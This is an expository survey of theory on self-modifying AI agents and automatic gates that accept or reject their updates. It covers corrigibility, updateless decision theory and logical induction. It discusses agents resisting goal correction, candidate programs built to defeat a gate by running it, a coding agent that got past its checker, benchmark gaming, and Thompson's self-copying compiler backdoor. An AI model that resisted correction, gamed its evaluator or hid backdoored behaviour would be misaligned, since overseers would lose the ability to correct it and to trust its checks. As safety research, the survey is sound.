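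The paper calls its good result for realistic agents "nearly tautological", because it measures success by the original utility function, which is what these agents maximise. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. That would leave the utility function unchanged but corrupt its input.

A more serious problem is that realistic agents keep bad goals as firmly as good ones. If the designers got the utility function wrong and try to fix it, the agent will resist. If they planned for the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to switch the learning off. It may also stop exploring its surroundings, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a related "utility-learning tension", a conflict between the rule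 an agent uses to select modifications and the conditions it needs to learn reliably.

Some researchers therefore try to design goals that permit correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as recursively corrigible if an agent with that goal accepts updates to it, and any agents the goal gives it reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. This is also a tiling condition, but the property each agent passes to the next is openness to correction. The paper also gives a test for the opposite danger, an agent that deliberately changes its own goal. The test caps the value of a future with a new goal at the value of the same future with the old one. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to tamper with its goal.

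### Small mistakes by an imperfect agent

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always picks the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption. Suppose an agent sometimes settles for an option whose expected utility is up to 0.01 below the best, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A modification that will ruin everything from 917 steps in the future reduces utility by up to 100, measured at that step. Discounting shrinks this loss to just under 0.01 today, so the agent may accept the modification. An agent with the same tolerance that couldn't modify itself would still make choices within 0.01 of the best at that step.

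If the tolerance is ε, the worst-case loss after *t* steps is ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This loss grows exponentially, and faster in agents that care less about the future. With γ at 0.9, it can reach the maximum in about 66 steps.

Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount rates. These agents don't make modifications that look bad to them, and being able to self-modify doesn't increase their worst-case loss. But that loss can be large from the start. With γ at 0.99 and an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs, Tětek and colleagues' formula, which is accurate to within a constant factor, gives a worst-case loss of 99.5 out of 100. All these figures are worst cases, and a typical agent may do much better. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026)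 classes Everitt and colleagues' work as conditional results for idealised agents, and treats as an open question how such requirements hold up when systems built on language models revise themselves many times.

### Updateless agents

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues want results for agents that must rely on a later decision without knowing what it will be. They treat a policy as a table listing an action for every possible observation. A self-modifying action overwrites entries in this table. Each such action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits.

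Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

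Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates its beliefs in the usual way will refuse to pay once it sees heads, because paying then only loses $10. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads and has no need to rewrite itself.

One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if the world is *fair*, meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on what it does and not on how it came to do it. The proof is that any self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without modifying anything, and in a fair world the two have the same expected utility.

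They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. It is also unrealistic, since a capable agent would have to work out its response to every possible observation in advance.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which can lead to poor coordination between its actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red in the other round, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is only $2. It therefore presses red, even though it would prefer to rewrite itself to press green in both rounds.

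A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore rule out such traps. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. The theorem follows, but they object that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

Their main theorem relies on more detailed assumptions. Suppose the agent is considering a modification that would force its later self to take a certain action. The argument that it gains nothing goes as follows:

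1. Forcing the action is worth exactly as much as leaving the later self alone and learning that it will take that action anyway. (This is a stronger fairness assumption.)
2. That is worth no more than learning that the later self will take the best action, whichever one it is.
3. Learning that the later self will do "whatever comes out of the maximisation" is worth at least as much as learning that it will take that particular best action. (They call this *Faith in Joint Argmax*.)
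4. The later self, choosing its action separately, makes the same choice as it would if both decisions were made together. (This excludes the trap with the buttons.)
5. The agent already knows that its later self chooses by maximising, so learning this changes nothing.

The agent therefore does at least as well by leaving its later self alone. It needs to know how its later self decides, but not what the decision will be.

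Step 3 assumes that the agent trusts its successor's judgement, which Demski and colleagues consider a rather strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption only rules out underestimating the successor, so an agent that overestimates its successor satisfies it as well as an accurate agent does.

The theorem also limits each modification to a single entry in the table and assumes that modifications always work. Demski and colleagues think they can relax the limit considerably but not remove it. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences. "Does not strictly prefer" also allows ties, so the agent may still modify itself when it expects to lose nothing.

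### Logical induction and self-trust

In these proofs, the agent assigns probabilities to the results of its own calculations. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner without this knowledge. Its probability for a mathematical statement works like the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders in this market are programs that run reasonably fast. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

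A logical inductor achieves some of what the theorem-proving agent couldn't. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, if the inductor's formal theory is consistent, the inductor learns to expect that the theory won't produce a contradiction within any stated period. It also develops a kind of trust in its own future probabilities.

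Part of this trust is that today's probability roughly equals the probability the reasoner expects to have later, but that isn't enough by itself. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%. It expects to know the answer tomorrow but to respond wrongly, assigning 0% if the statement is true and 100% if it is false. The probability it expects to have tomorrow averages 50%, the same as today's, but it doesn't trust its future self.

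The stronger requirement is that if the reasoner learned that its later probability for a statement would be above 70%, it would now give the statement a probability of at least about 70%. This fails for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 70%", because a reasoner that learns its later probability will be above 70% knows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the sharp cut-off at 70% with a condition that takes effect gradually over a small range. They prove that logical inductors trust their future selves in this modified sense in the long run.

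The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run, which may be far off. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor would still be one if someone set all of its probabilities to zero on day 23. The guarantees therefore don't protect an agent that has to decide about a rewrite on that day.

Small errors also add up over a series of decisions. Suppose an agent's best plan takes 1,000 days and is worthless if abandoned. If the agent is 99.9% sure on each day that it will continue, it gives itself only a 37% chance of finishing, and may reasonably never start. Sam Eisenstat found a tiling result for logical inductors, but it covers only a fixed number of steps and only alternatives that the agent can work out in advance, so the agent hardly needs to trust its future self.

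UDT adds another difficulty because it relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

An agent also learns little about choices it never makes, including rewrites that it rejects, so its estimates for them become less and less meaningful. Occasional random experiments would help, but they can invalidate a proof that the agent will preserve its design. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* argues that an expected-utility maximiser will keep choosing successors of its own kind if, among other things, it can work out what any rival program would do and copy the action. This argument fails if the agent experiments, because its future self then won't always choose the best action.

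Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions in *Understanding Trust*. Demski reports in *understanding trust project update* that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions that always work. Instead, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. He calls this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice. An error of ε in step 3 passes through the rest of the proof without growing, so the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε. Under further assumptions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but large errors can still keep occurring. For example, an agent that is badly wrong on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only 20 bad days in the first million, but its accuracy on the other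 days won't undo a permanent rewrite it makes on one of them.

### Stable and wrong

These theorems give conditions under which an agent will keep its way of deciding, but an agent may also keep a bad one. A commenter on *Why Reflective Stability is Important* observes that an agent might wrongly conclude, using its own decision theory, that the theory is the best.

Suppose an agent buys tickets that each cost 75 cents and pay $1 if a particular event happens. It gives each event a probability of 0.9, but only 60% of the events happen. Its engineers offer a correction that would replace 0.9 with 0.6 in all such cases.

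The agent judges the correction using its current probability of 0.9. At that probability, a ticket is worth 90 cents, so 100 tickets bring an expected profit of $15. The corrected agent would value a ticket at only 60 cents and wouldn't buy any. The agent therefore calculates that the correction would cost it $15 per 100 tickets, and declines. In fact, the agent loses $15 on every 100 tickets it buys, and the correction would prevent that loss.

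The agent calculated correctly. Like a realistic agent, it used its present goals and accurately predicted how the corrected version would behave. It would reject a change to 0.6 every time for the same reason.

The agent could change its mind by looking at results, as long as it gives some probability to being wrong. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that events it gives a probability of 0.9 really happen 60% of the time, and otherwise believes they happen 90% of the time. The odds that it is wrong are multiplied by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, each time such an event happens, and by 0.4/0.1, or four, each time one doesn't. If the true rate is 60%, ten typical results would include six events that happen and four that don't, which would multiply the odds by about 22.

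| Results seen | Agent's probability that it is wrong | Its value for the correction, per 100 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −$14.97 |
| 10 | 2.2% | −$14.34 |
| 20 | 34% | −$4.93 |
| 30 | 92% | +$12.57 |

After 30 results, the agent accepts the correction. It would have needed about 50 if it had started with a one-in-a-million estimate of the chance that it was wrong. If that estimate had been zero, no number of results would have been enough, and the agent would have attributed its losses to bad luck. The engineers' advice has less effect than the results. If the agent believes that the engineers are right nine times out of ten, their recommendation raises its estimate from 0.1% to only 0.9%.

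Logical inductors have a built-in version of this remedy. If an inductor kept pricing such statements at 90 cents, a trader could sell shares in them and make an average of 30 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error in such a series shrinks to zero if the answers arrive soon enough for traders to learn from them. The ticket agent also needs to see the answers, in a record it can't edit.

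### Using a faculty to check itself

Even an agent with a perfect record of results has to use its own memory and reasoning to interpret them. Similarly, people can test their eyesight by comparing what they thought they saw with what was there, but they usually find out what was there by looking. The philosopher William Alston called this *epistemic circularity*.

Alston argued that such a check needn't be worthless. People rely on their eyesight when they accept its premises, but "Eyesight is reliable" isn't one of those premises. If eyesight is reliable, they may be justified in accepting the premises, and so the conclusion. But he acknowledged that someone who consults a crystal ball could defend the ball in the same way, by using it to confirm its own predictions.

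Yudkowsky takes a similar view in his essay "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom". He argues that a mind can examine itself only with its own abilities, so it should use all of them, including the ones it is examining. He doesn't think this is the same as taking those abilities on faith, because the mind may find something to change.

This reply is convincing when the check could have failed. The ticket agent's record could have shown that 90% of the events happened, but it showed that only 60% did. The agent used its memory and arithmetic to find a fault in its forecasts, much as someone can use a spelling rule to find a fault in a dictionary. But when the agent valued the correction using only the disputed probability, the answer was bound to favour that probability.

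A check that could fail still won't persuade every possible mind. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that expects the opposite of whatever has happened before. If someone points out that this way of reasoning has always failed, the mind will take those failures as a sign that the reasoning is about to work.

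## An automatic test that accepts or rejects updates

Most gates in use are ordinary programs, such as test suites and reward models. Moser and colleagues proved that no such program can accept every improvement and nothing else, which would make it both complete and sound. This holds even if the quality it judges is very simple.

### A candidate that does the opposite

In the proof, a program's quality depends on a single run. The true score *J*(*p*) is 1 if program *p*, started with input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise, including when *p* runs forever, *J*(*p*) is 0. The gate *V* reads the texts of the current program *p* and the proposed program *q*, and always stops after either accepting or rejecting *q*.

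Suppose that some *V* is sound and complete, and let *p* be a program that just outputs 0. Someone then proposes a program *q* that contains a copy of *V* and works as follows:

1. *q* obtains its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows.
2. *q* runs *V* to find out whether *V* accepts *q* as a replacement for *p*.
3. If *V* accepts, *q* outputs 0. If *V* rejects, *q* outputs 1.

If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so *V* isn't sound. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is better than *p*, so *V* isn't complete.

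The same trick works for more realistic scores. A replacement spell-checker could contain a copy of the gate, flag every word as misspelled if the gate accepts the replacement, and work perfectly if the gate rejects it. The proof assumes only that the score depends on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some program scores better than another.

It also matters that the gate always stops. Suppose the gate ran *q* for as long as necessary and accepted *q* if it output 1. With this *p*, the gate would accept every improvement and nothing else. Given the contrary *q*, the gate would wait for *q*'s output while *q* waited for the gate's verdict. Neither would ever finish, so *q* would never output 1, and not accepting it would be correct. But engineers waiting for a verdict would never know whether to wait longer.

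### Rice's theorem

This result is closely related to Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The usual proof starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) also gives this proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

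Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program flags the word "recieve". To find out whether a program M stops on a given input, a programmer could write a spell-checker that first runs M on that input and then checks spelling normally. This spell-checker flags "recieve" if and only if M stops. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Once the current program is fixed, "is better than the current program" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues accept that their first theorem is then close to a restatement of Rice's. But their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the gate by running it. They see this as a formal version of a system learning to exploit its evaluator. They prove two more theorems, one about searching for improvements and one about limits that restore the guarantees, and have formalised all three in Lean, a language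 in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

A developer may need only one good update rather than a verdict on every proposal. The second theorem concerns a *searcher*, a program that takes as input the current program and the code of another program that generates a list of proposals. The searcher must always stop, and must either return a proposal from the list or report that it found nothing. It is sound if everything it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it returns something whenever the list contains an improvement. Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule out a searcher that is both sound and weakly complete, because the searcher may skip any proposal it can't classify.

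The counterexample is a list whose first entry is a new program *q* and whose other entries are all copies of *p*. The program *q* runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher returns *q*, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns *q*, then *q* is no better than *p*. If it returns a copy of *p*, that isn't an improvement either. If it reports that it found nothing, it has missed *q*, which is an improvement in that case.

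Randomness doesn't help, even though *q* can't do the opposite of a verdict that depends on coin tosses. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time for every candidate. Because it always stops, only a finite number of toss sequences can occur for any one candidate. If it tosses ten coins, for example, there are 1,024 sequences. A program without coins could run the gate on each sequence and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. But the first theorem shows that no such program exists, so the coin-tossing gate can't exist either.

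Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to build *q*, but *q* still exists, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. Secrecy also tends to weaken, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate by querying it, seeing which updates it accepted before, or reading a reviewer's comments. A gate that changes over time has a different *q* for each state it can be in.

Moser and colleagues' theorems cover only fully automatic gates, so they don't apply to gates that consult a person. A candidate program can't run a person as one of its steps, but this doesn't make people reliable judges, because a proposer can still learn what a particular person tends to approve.

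### What time limits restore

The guarantees hold again if the score depends only on what the searcher can observe in a fixed time. Let the *bounded score* of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, say 1,000, and let the searcher test only the first 20 proposals. It runs the current program for up to 1,000 steps, does the same for each proposal, and returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score. It also needs a time limit on generating each proposal, in case the program that makes the list gets stuck. The third theorem is that this searcher always stops, returns only improvements in the bounded score, and finds one if the 20 proposals include one.

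The contrary program *q* no longer defeats the searcher. To do the opposite of the searcher's verdict, *q* has to run the searcher, which takes more than 1,000 steps because it runs *q* and the other programs for up to 1,000 steps each. So *q* runs out of time and scores 0, and the searcher correctly passes it over. The step limits can differ between programs, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

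For agents that interact with an environment, a time limit alone isn't enough for this guarantee. Moser and colleagues recover it if the agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations, a limited number of steps, and rewards and probabilities that are exact fractions. Otherwise, a program may be able to estimate two agents' expected rewards to any precision but never establish which is higher, because they might be equal. The test can then accept only updates that are better by some minimum margin.

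### A rising score and a worsening system

These guarantees concern the bounded score, and the true score may move in the opposite direction. Suppose a benchmark has six problems and allows one minute for each. The first version of a system solves all six but takes two minutes on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast on one problem and unable to solve another.

| Version | Solved within one minute | Solved in two minutes | Not solved | Benchmark score | True score |
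|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that accepts an update exactly when it raises the benchmark score will accept all three, and the system will end up solving half as many problems. Moser and colleagues prove that this can happen with any even number of problems. No program in the series runs the gate or tries to fool it. By version 3 the two scores agree, so someone who compared them only then would conclude that the benchmark was accurate.

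Whether the system has got worse depends on what it is for. If an answer that takes two minutes is useless, the benchmark measures the right thing and every update was an improvement. If such an answer is still useful, the system has got worse, and a test with a longer limit would show the decline, with scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3 at three minutes per problem. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest testing each update with a short limit and occasionally retesting with a longer one. This helps only if the longer limit is long enough, and they leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

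### Learning from a limited number of examples

Even with unlimited time, a gate can test an update on only a sample of the situations the system will meet. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, by Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin, concerns systems that learn from such samples while also changing how they learn. Such a system risks becoming so flexible that it can fit any sample, and a good fit is then no longer evidence that it will do well in other situations.

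The standard measure of this flexibility, or *capacity*, is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Suppose an agent tries to predict from the water temperature whether its pump will jam, and considers only rules of the form "the pump jams at *k* degrees or above". With one past reading, at 20 degrees, some value of *k* fits either result. With two, at 20 and 30 degrees, no value of *k* fits a jam at 20 and no jam at 30. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of readings for which the family can fit every possible pattern of results, so here it is 1.

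Now suppose the agent redesigns itself to draw a curve through the temperatures and predict a jam wherever the curve is above zero. If the curve is a polynomial of degree *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1, so a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any pattern of results for ten different temperatures, even if the results came from coin tosses. A perfect fit to ten readings then gives no reason to trust the prediction for an eleventh. But raising the degree never makes the best available fit worse, so an agent that looks only at fit has no reason to stop raising the degree.

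Wang, Dorchen and Jin call a family of rules *learnable* if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever process produces them. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite capacity, as measured by VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Each version could consider only one rule, with a VC dimension of 0, and the whole collection could still fit any pattern if the rules differed without limit from version to version.

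Wang, Dorchen and Jin distinguish five kinds of change, and ask of each whether it affects the rules that the agent can reach.

| What the agent changes | Example | Effect on the rules it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Its learning algorithm | It takes larger steps during training | None, if the family of rules stays the same |
| Its representation | It uses polynomials of higher degree | May add new rules |
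| Its architecture | It adds a planner or another layer | May add new rules |
| The machine it runs on | It moves to a faster computer | None, if the new machine can compute the same things |
| How it chooses changes | It stops considering large redesigns | May exclude some rules |

Moving to a weaker machine can also prevent learning, even if the family of rules is simple. If *k* can be any whole number, some values will be too large for a machine with a fixed amount of memory to store.

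The claim that sensible-looking changes can destroy learnability depends on further assumptions. The proof assumes that the agent can always find a change that increases its capacity without making the fit worse, and that its utility function directly rewards extra capacity. An agent without such a reward might stop once it fitted the data well. Learning may also succeed without the guarantee. As the three authors acknowledge, modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their theorems also assume that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging process, whereas an agent that acts in the world influences what it sees next.

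The proposed gate accepts a new version only if it stays within a family of rules of limited capacity that the designers chose in advance, and does clearly better on a separate set of validation examples. Suppose this set is large enough to measure the error rate of every rule in the family to within one percentage point, and the gate requires the measured error to fall by at least four points. At most two of those points can come from mismeasuring the old and new versions, so each accepted update reduces the true error by at least two points. If the first version is wrong 30% of the time and the best rule in the family 10% of the time, the gate will accept at most ten updates.

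The agent can use the same validation examples for every update, because the one-point margin covers the whole family at once. With high probability, this gate never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, but it rejects real improvements of only one point. It protects the agent only while the agent can't weaken it. If the agent can edit the gate, something else has to check those edits, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't claim to have solved that problem.

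In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), the same three researchers point out that excess capacity can also make a system harder to correct. If engineers give a very flexible agent ten corrections, it may learn them as ten exceptions and otherwise behave as before. It would then pass a test on those ten cases without having learned the general lesson.

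### Gates that make only one kind of mistake

None of these theorems rules out useful gates. They show that every gate misjudges some program, but that program may be one nobody would propose. The contrary program is built only to defeat one particular gate, and an engineer who saw it in a list of proposals would reject it. The theorems matter more when the proposer has learned what the gate accepts, and a real coding agent has already defeated its checker by simpler means.

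Developers can also give up completeness and keep soundness, for example by requiring a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that, for the score in their first theorem, such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. Proving that *q* is better than *p* requires proving that *p* never outputs 1, and *p* may run forever. No program can list all the true facts of this kind, but a program can list every update that the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could complete the list by adding them by hand.

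*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence and limits the chance that the gate will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. Suppose the developers choose a limit of 5%. They could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first proposal and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth proposal would then get only about 0.005%. It would need much stronger evidence than the first, and the gate would reject more real improvements as time went on. This doesn't contradict the result about coin-tossing gates, because the method limits only wrong acceptances. The guarantee applies only to the measure that the developers chose. If they chose the benchmark with the one-minute limit, all three harmful updates would count as improvements.

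The number of good updates a cautious gate rejects depends on how the gate works. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe with gates that prove them safe. A classifier might give each update a score and accept those above a cut-off. Suppose the scores of unsafe updates follow a bell curve, and those of safe updates follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. To accept only one in a million unsafe updates, the cut-off has to be about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. This is about 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, so the gate accepts only about 87 of every million safe updates.

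The result depends heavily on how well the scores separate the two groups. If the averages were three standard deviations apart, the gate would accept about 40,000 of every million safe updates. But Scrivens also proves that if the two groups overlap and the permitted risk falls fast enough, for example in proportion to 1/*n*² for the *n*th update, the expected number of safe updates that a classifier accepts is finite, however long the system runs. This needn't hold if the permitted risk falls more slowly.

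A gate that proves updates safe avoids this tradeoff. One version starts from weights known to be safe, calculates how quickly the system's behaviour can change as its weights change, and accepts only updates too small to make it unsafe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only a small set of added weights. If the estimate of how quickly the behaviour could change was correct, the gate accepted about 35% of the safe updates and no unsafe ones. Such a gate helps little with a large redesign, because it rejects even safe changes that are too far from the starting point.

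### Systems that keep changing

Even systems that never change are hard to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that no program can verify the alignment of every AI model, using the example of a model built to fool its verifier. It proposes building only systems that are certain to stop, but that isn't enough by itself. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs some other program for *n* steps, and misbehaves if the other program has finished by then. It always stops, but finding out whether it ever misbehaves would mean solving the halting problem. If the number of possible inputs is also finite, a checker can try them all. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this may take far too long even for one finite system, and that no program can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems.

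Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a fixed rule turns each version of a self-modifying system into the next. Under certain assumptions about the rule, no program can decide, for every system, whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether a program keeps its safety status when updated is a property of its behaviour.

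The paper also claims that no program can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when told that the present one is. It concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. There, a system is safe if it gives an answer to every input. The update rule keeps the system's answer to the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. Every updated version is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe can predict that the next one won't be. The present version's safety is the only thing that no program can decide.

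Gumbau Mezquita has a stronger argument about tests. Suppose the gate tests version 1 on inputs 0 and 1, version 2 on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. Each version could answer all its test inputs correctly and every later input wrongly, so the system would pass every test and never be safe. This requires the system to know which inputs the gate will use. If the gate instead picked 300 cases at random from real use, a system that failed in 1% of cases would have a 95% chance of failing at least one test. Random tests are much less likely to catch a one-in-a-million failure, which may still matter if it is serious.

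### Building systems that can be checked

Developers can require updates to have a form that they know how to check, even if this excludes some programs that might be improvements. For example, the pump agent's designers could add a simple switch that cuts off the pump whenever the water comes within ten centimetres of the rim. If no update can alter the switch, the agent can change any of its other code and the tank still won't overflow, as long as the switch works.

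Gumbau Mezquita calls this approach *shielding* and counts the lost freedom as its drawback, though the pump agent loses little. The paper also argues that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises, but the switch only has to measure the water level, not predict what the agent will do. Few goals are so easy to enforce at a single point. For example, no one knows how to build a similar switch that would prevent an agent from giving bad advice.

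Even when checking is possible, it can take a lot of computing time or memory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results on this. For a common type of neural network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For one theoretical version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, such checking is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. These are worst cases, and developers can sometimes avoid them by keeping the part they need to check small.

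*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate designed in this way. The gate must obey five rules, including that the system proposing changes can't edit it. Only 72 inputs can reach the gate, so its designers could check the rules for all of them. In one experiment with a small model, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy on new questions from 20% to 70% and rejected one that lowered accuracy. The exhaustive check covers how the gate responds to test results, but not whether the tests measure the right thing. If the results came from the benchmark with the one-minute limit, a gate could follow all its rules and still approve the updates that halved the number of problems solved.

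## Thompson's compiler and hidden behaviour that copies itself

Engineers usually read a gate's source code to learn what it does, but the computer runs a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that a compiler made from that source. A malicious compiler can make a binary that does something different from what the source says. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could add hidden behaviour to other programs and to every later version of itself, without that behaviour appearing in any source code.

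### Why a compiler compiles its own source

A compiler is a program too, with source code and a binary. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. To turn the source of a C compiler written in C into a binary, they need a working C compiler, and they usually use the previous version. They compile the source of version 5 with the binary of version 4, which they compiled with version 3, and so on. The series has to begin with a compiler that someone wrote in another language or directly in machine instructions.

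Developers also have good reasons to compile version 5 again with version 5 itself. If the new version produces faster programs, recompiling makes the compiler faster too. It also tests the compiler, because the result should be able to reproduce its own binary exactly.

A compiler's behaviour therefore depends on both its source and the binary that compiled it. The choice of binary usually doesn't matter, because every correct compiler gives the source the same meaning, but Thompson found a way to make it matter.

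### A number that appears in no source code

Thompson (1984) explained the attack in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He began with quines, which are programs that print their own source code, and pointed out that a quine can carry any amount of extra code and reproduce that as well.

The next stage is harmless. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with a number, usually 10. The part of the compiler's source that does this can, in effect, define `\n` as `\n`. This works, despite looking circular, because the compiler binary that compiles the line already contains the number.

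Now suppose the developers want to add `\v`, the vertical tab, whose number is 11.

| Build | What the compiler's source says | Binary that compiles it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "`\v` means `\v`" | Has no number for `\v` | An error |
| 2 | "`\v` means 11" | Has no number for `\v` | A binary that turns `\v` into 11 |
| 3 | "`\v` means `\v`" | Turns `\v` into 11 | Another binary that turns `\v` into 11 |

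After the third build, the number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later binary contains it. Thompson compared this to learning, because the developers have to tell the compiler the value only once.

### The tampered compiler

In the last stage, Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. The *login code* looks for the Unix login program's source and makes the compiled version accept a secret password as well as the user's own. The *copying code* looks for the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces when compiling it, using a quine to reproduce their text. After compiling the modified source once, Thompson could delete both pieces from it.

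| Build | Source | Compiler binary used | Resulting binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compiler, with both pieces | Untampered | Tampered compiler |
| 2 | Compiler, clean | Tampered | Tampered compiler |
| 3 | Login program, clean | Tampered | Login program that accepts the secret password |
| 4 | Next version of the compiler, clean | Tampered | Tampered compiler |

From build 2 onwards, all the source code is clean. If engineers suspect the login program or the compiler, they can recompile both, starting with the compiler, but both will still come out tampered. Reading the source more carefully can't help, because the same clean source can produce a tampered or an untampered binary, depending on the compiler used.

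Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on a simulated Unix system. Cox (2023) reports in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that the clean source compiled to a file of 10,724 bytes with an untampered compiler and 12,918 bytes with the tampered one. The whole attack took 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

The extra 2,194 bytes are present in the binary, but finding them means reading machine instructions, which is much harder than reading source code. It also usually requires other programs, which a tampered compiler may have compiled too. Thompson's compiler had an option that printed the source after a first round of processing. This would have revealed the inserted text, so his code did nothing when someone used that option.

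The attack works only if the copying code can recognise the compiler's source. If the developers rewrite the lines it looks for, the next binary will not contain the hidden code. An attacker can reduce this risk by making the code look for several different passages, so that at least one is likely to remain unchanged.

### Where the idea came from, and what happened to it

Thompson had read about the possibility in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify, and he asked readers for the reference. It was *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a study of the Multics operating system. A secret entrance hidden in a program's binary doesn't show in the source, but it disappears when someone recompiles the program. Karger and Schell suggested that an attacker could put the entrance in the compiler, so that it would "survive even a complete recompilation of the entire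 system".

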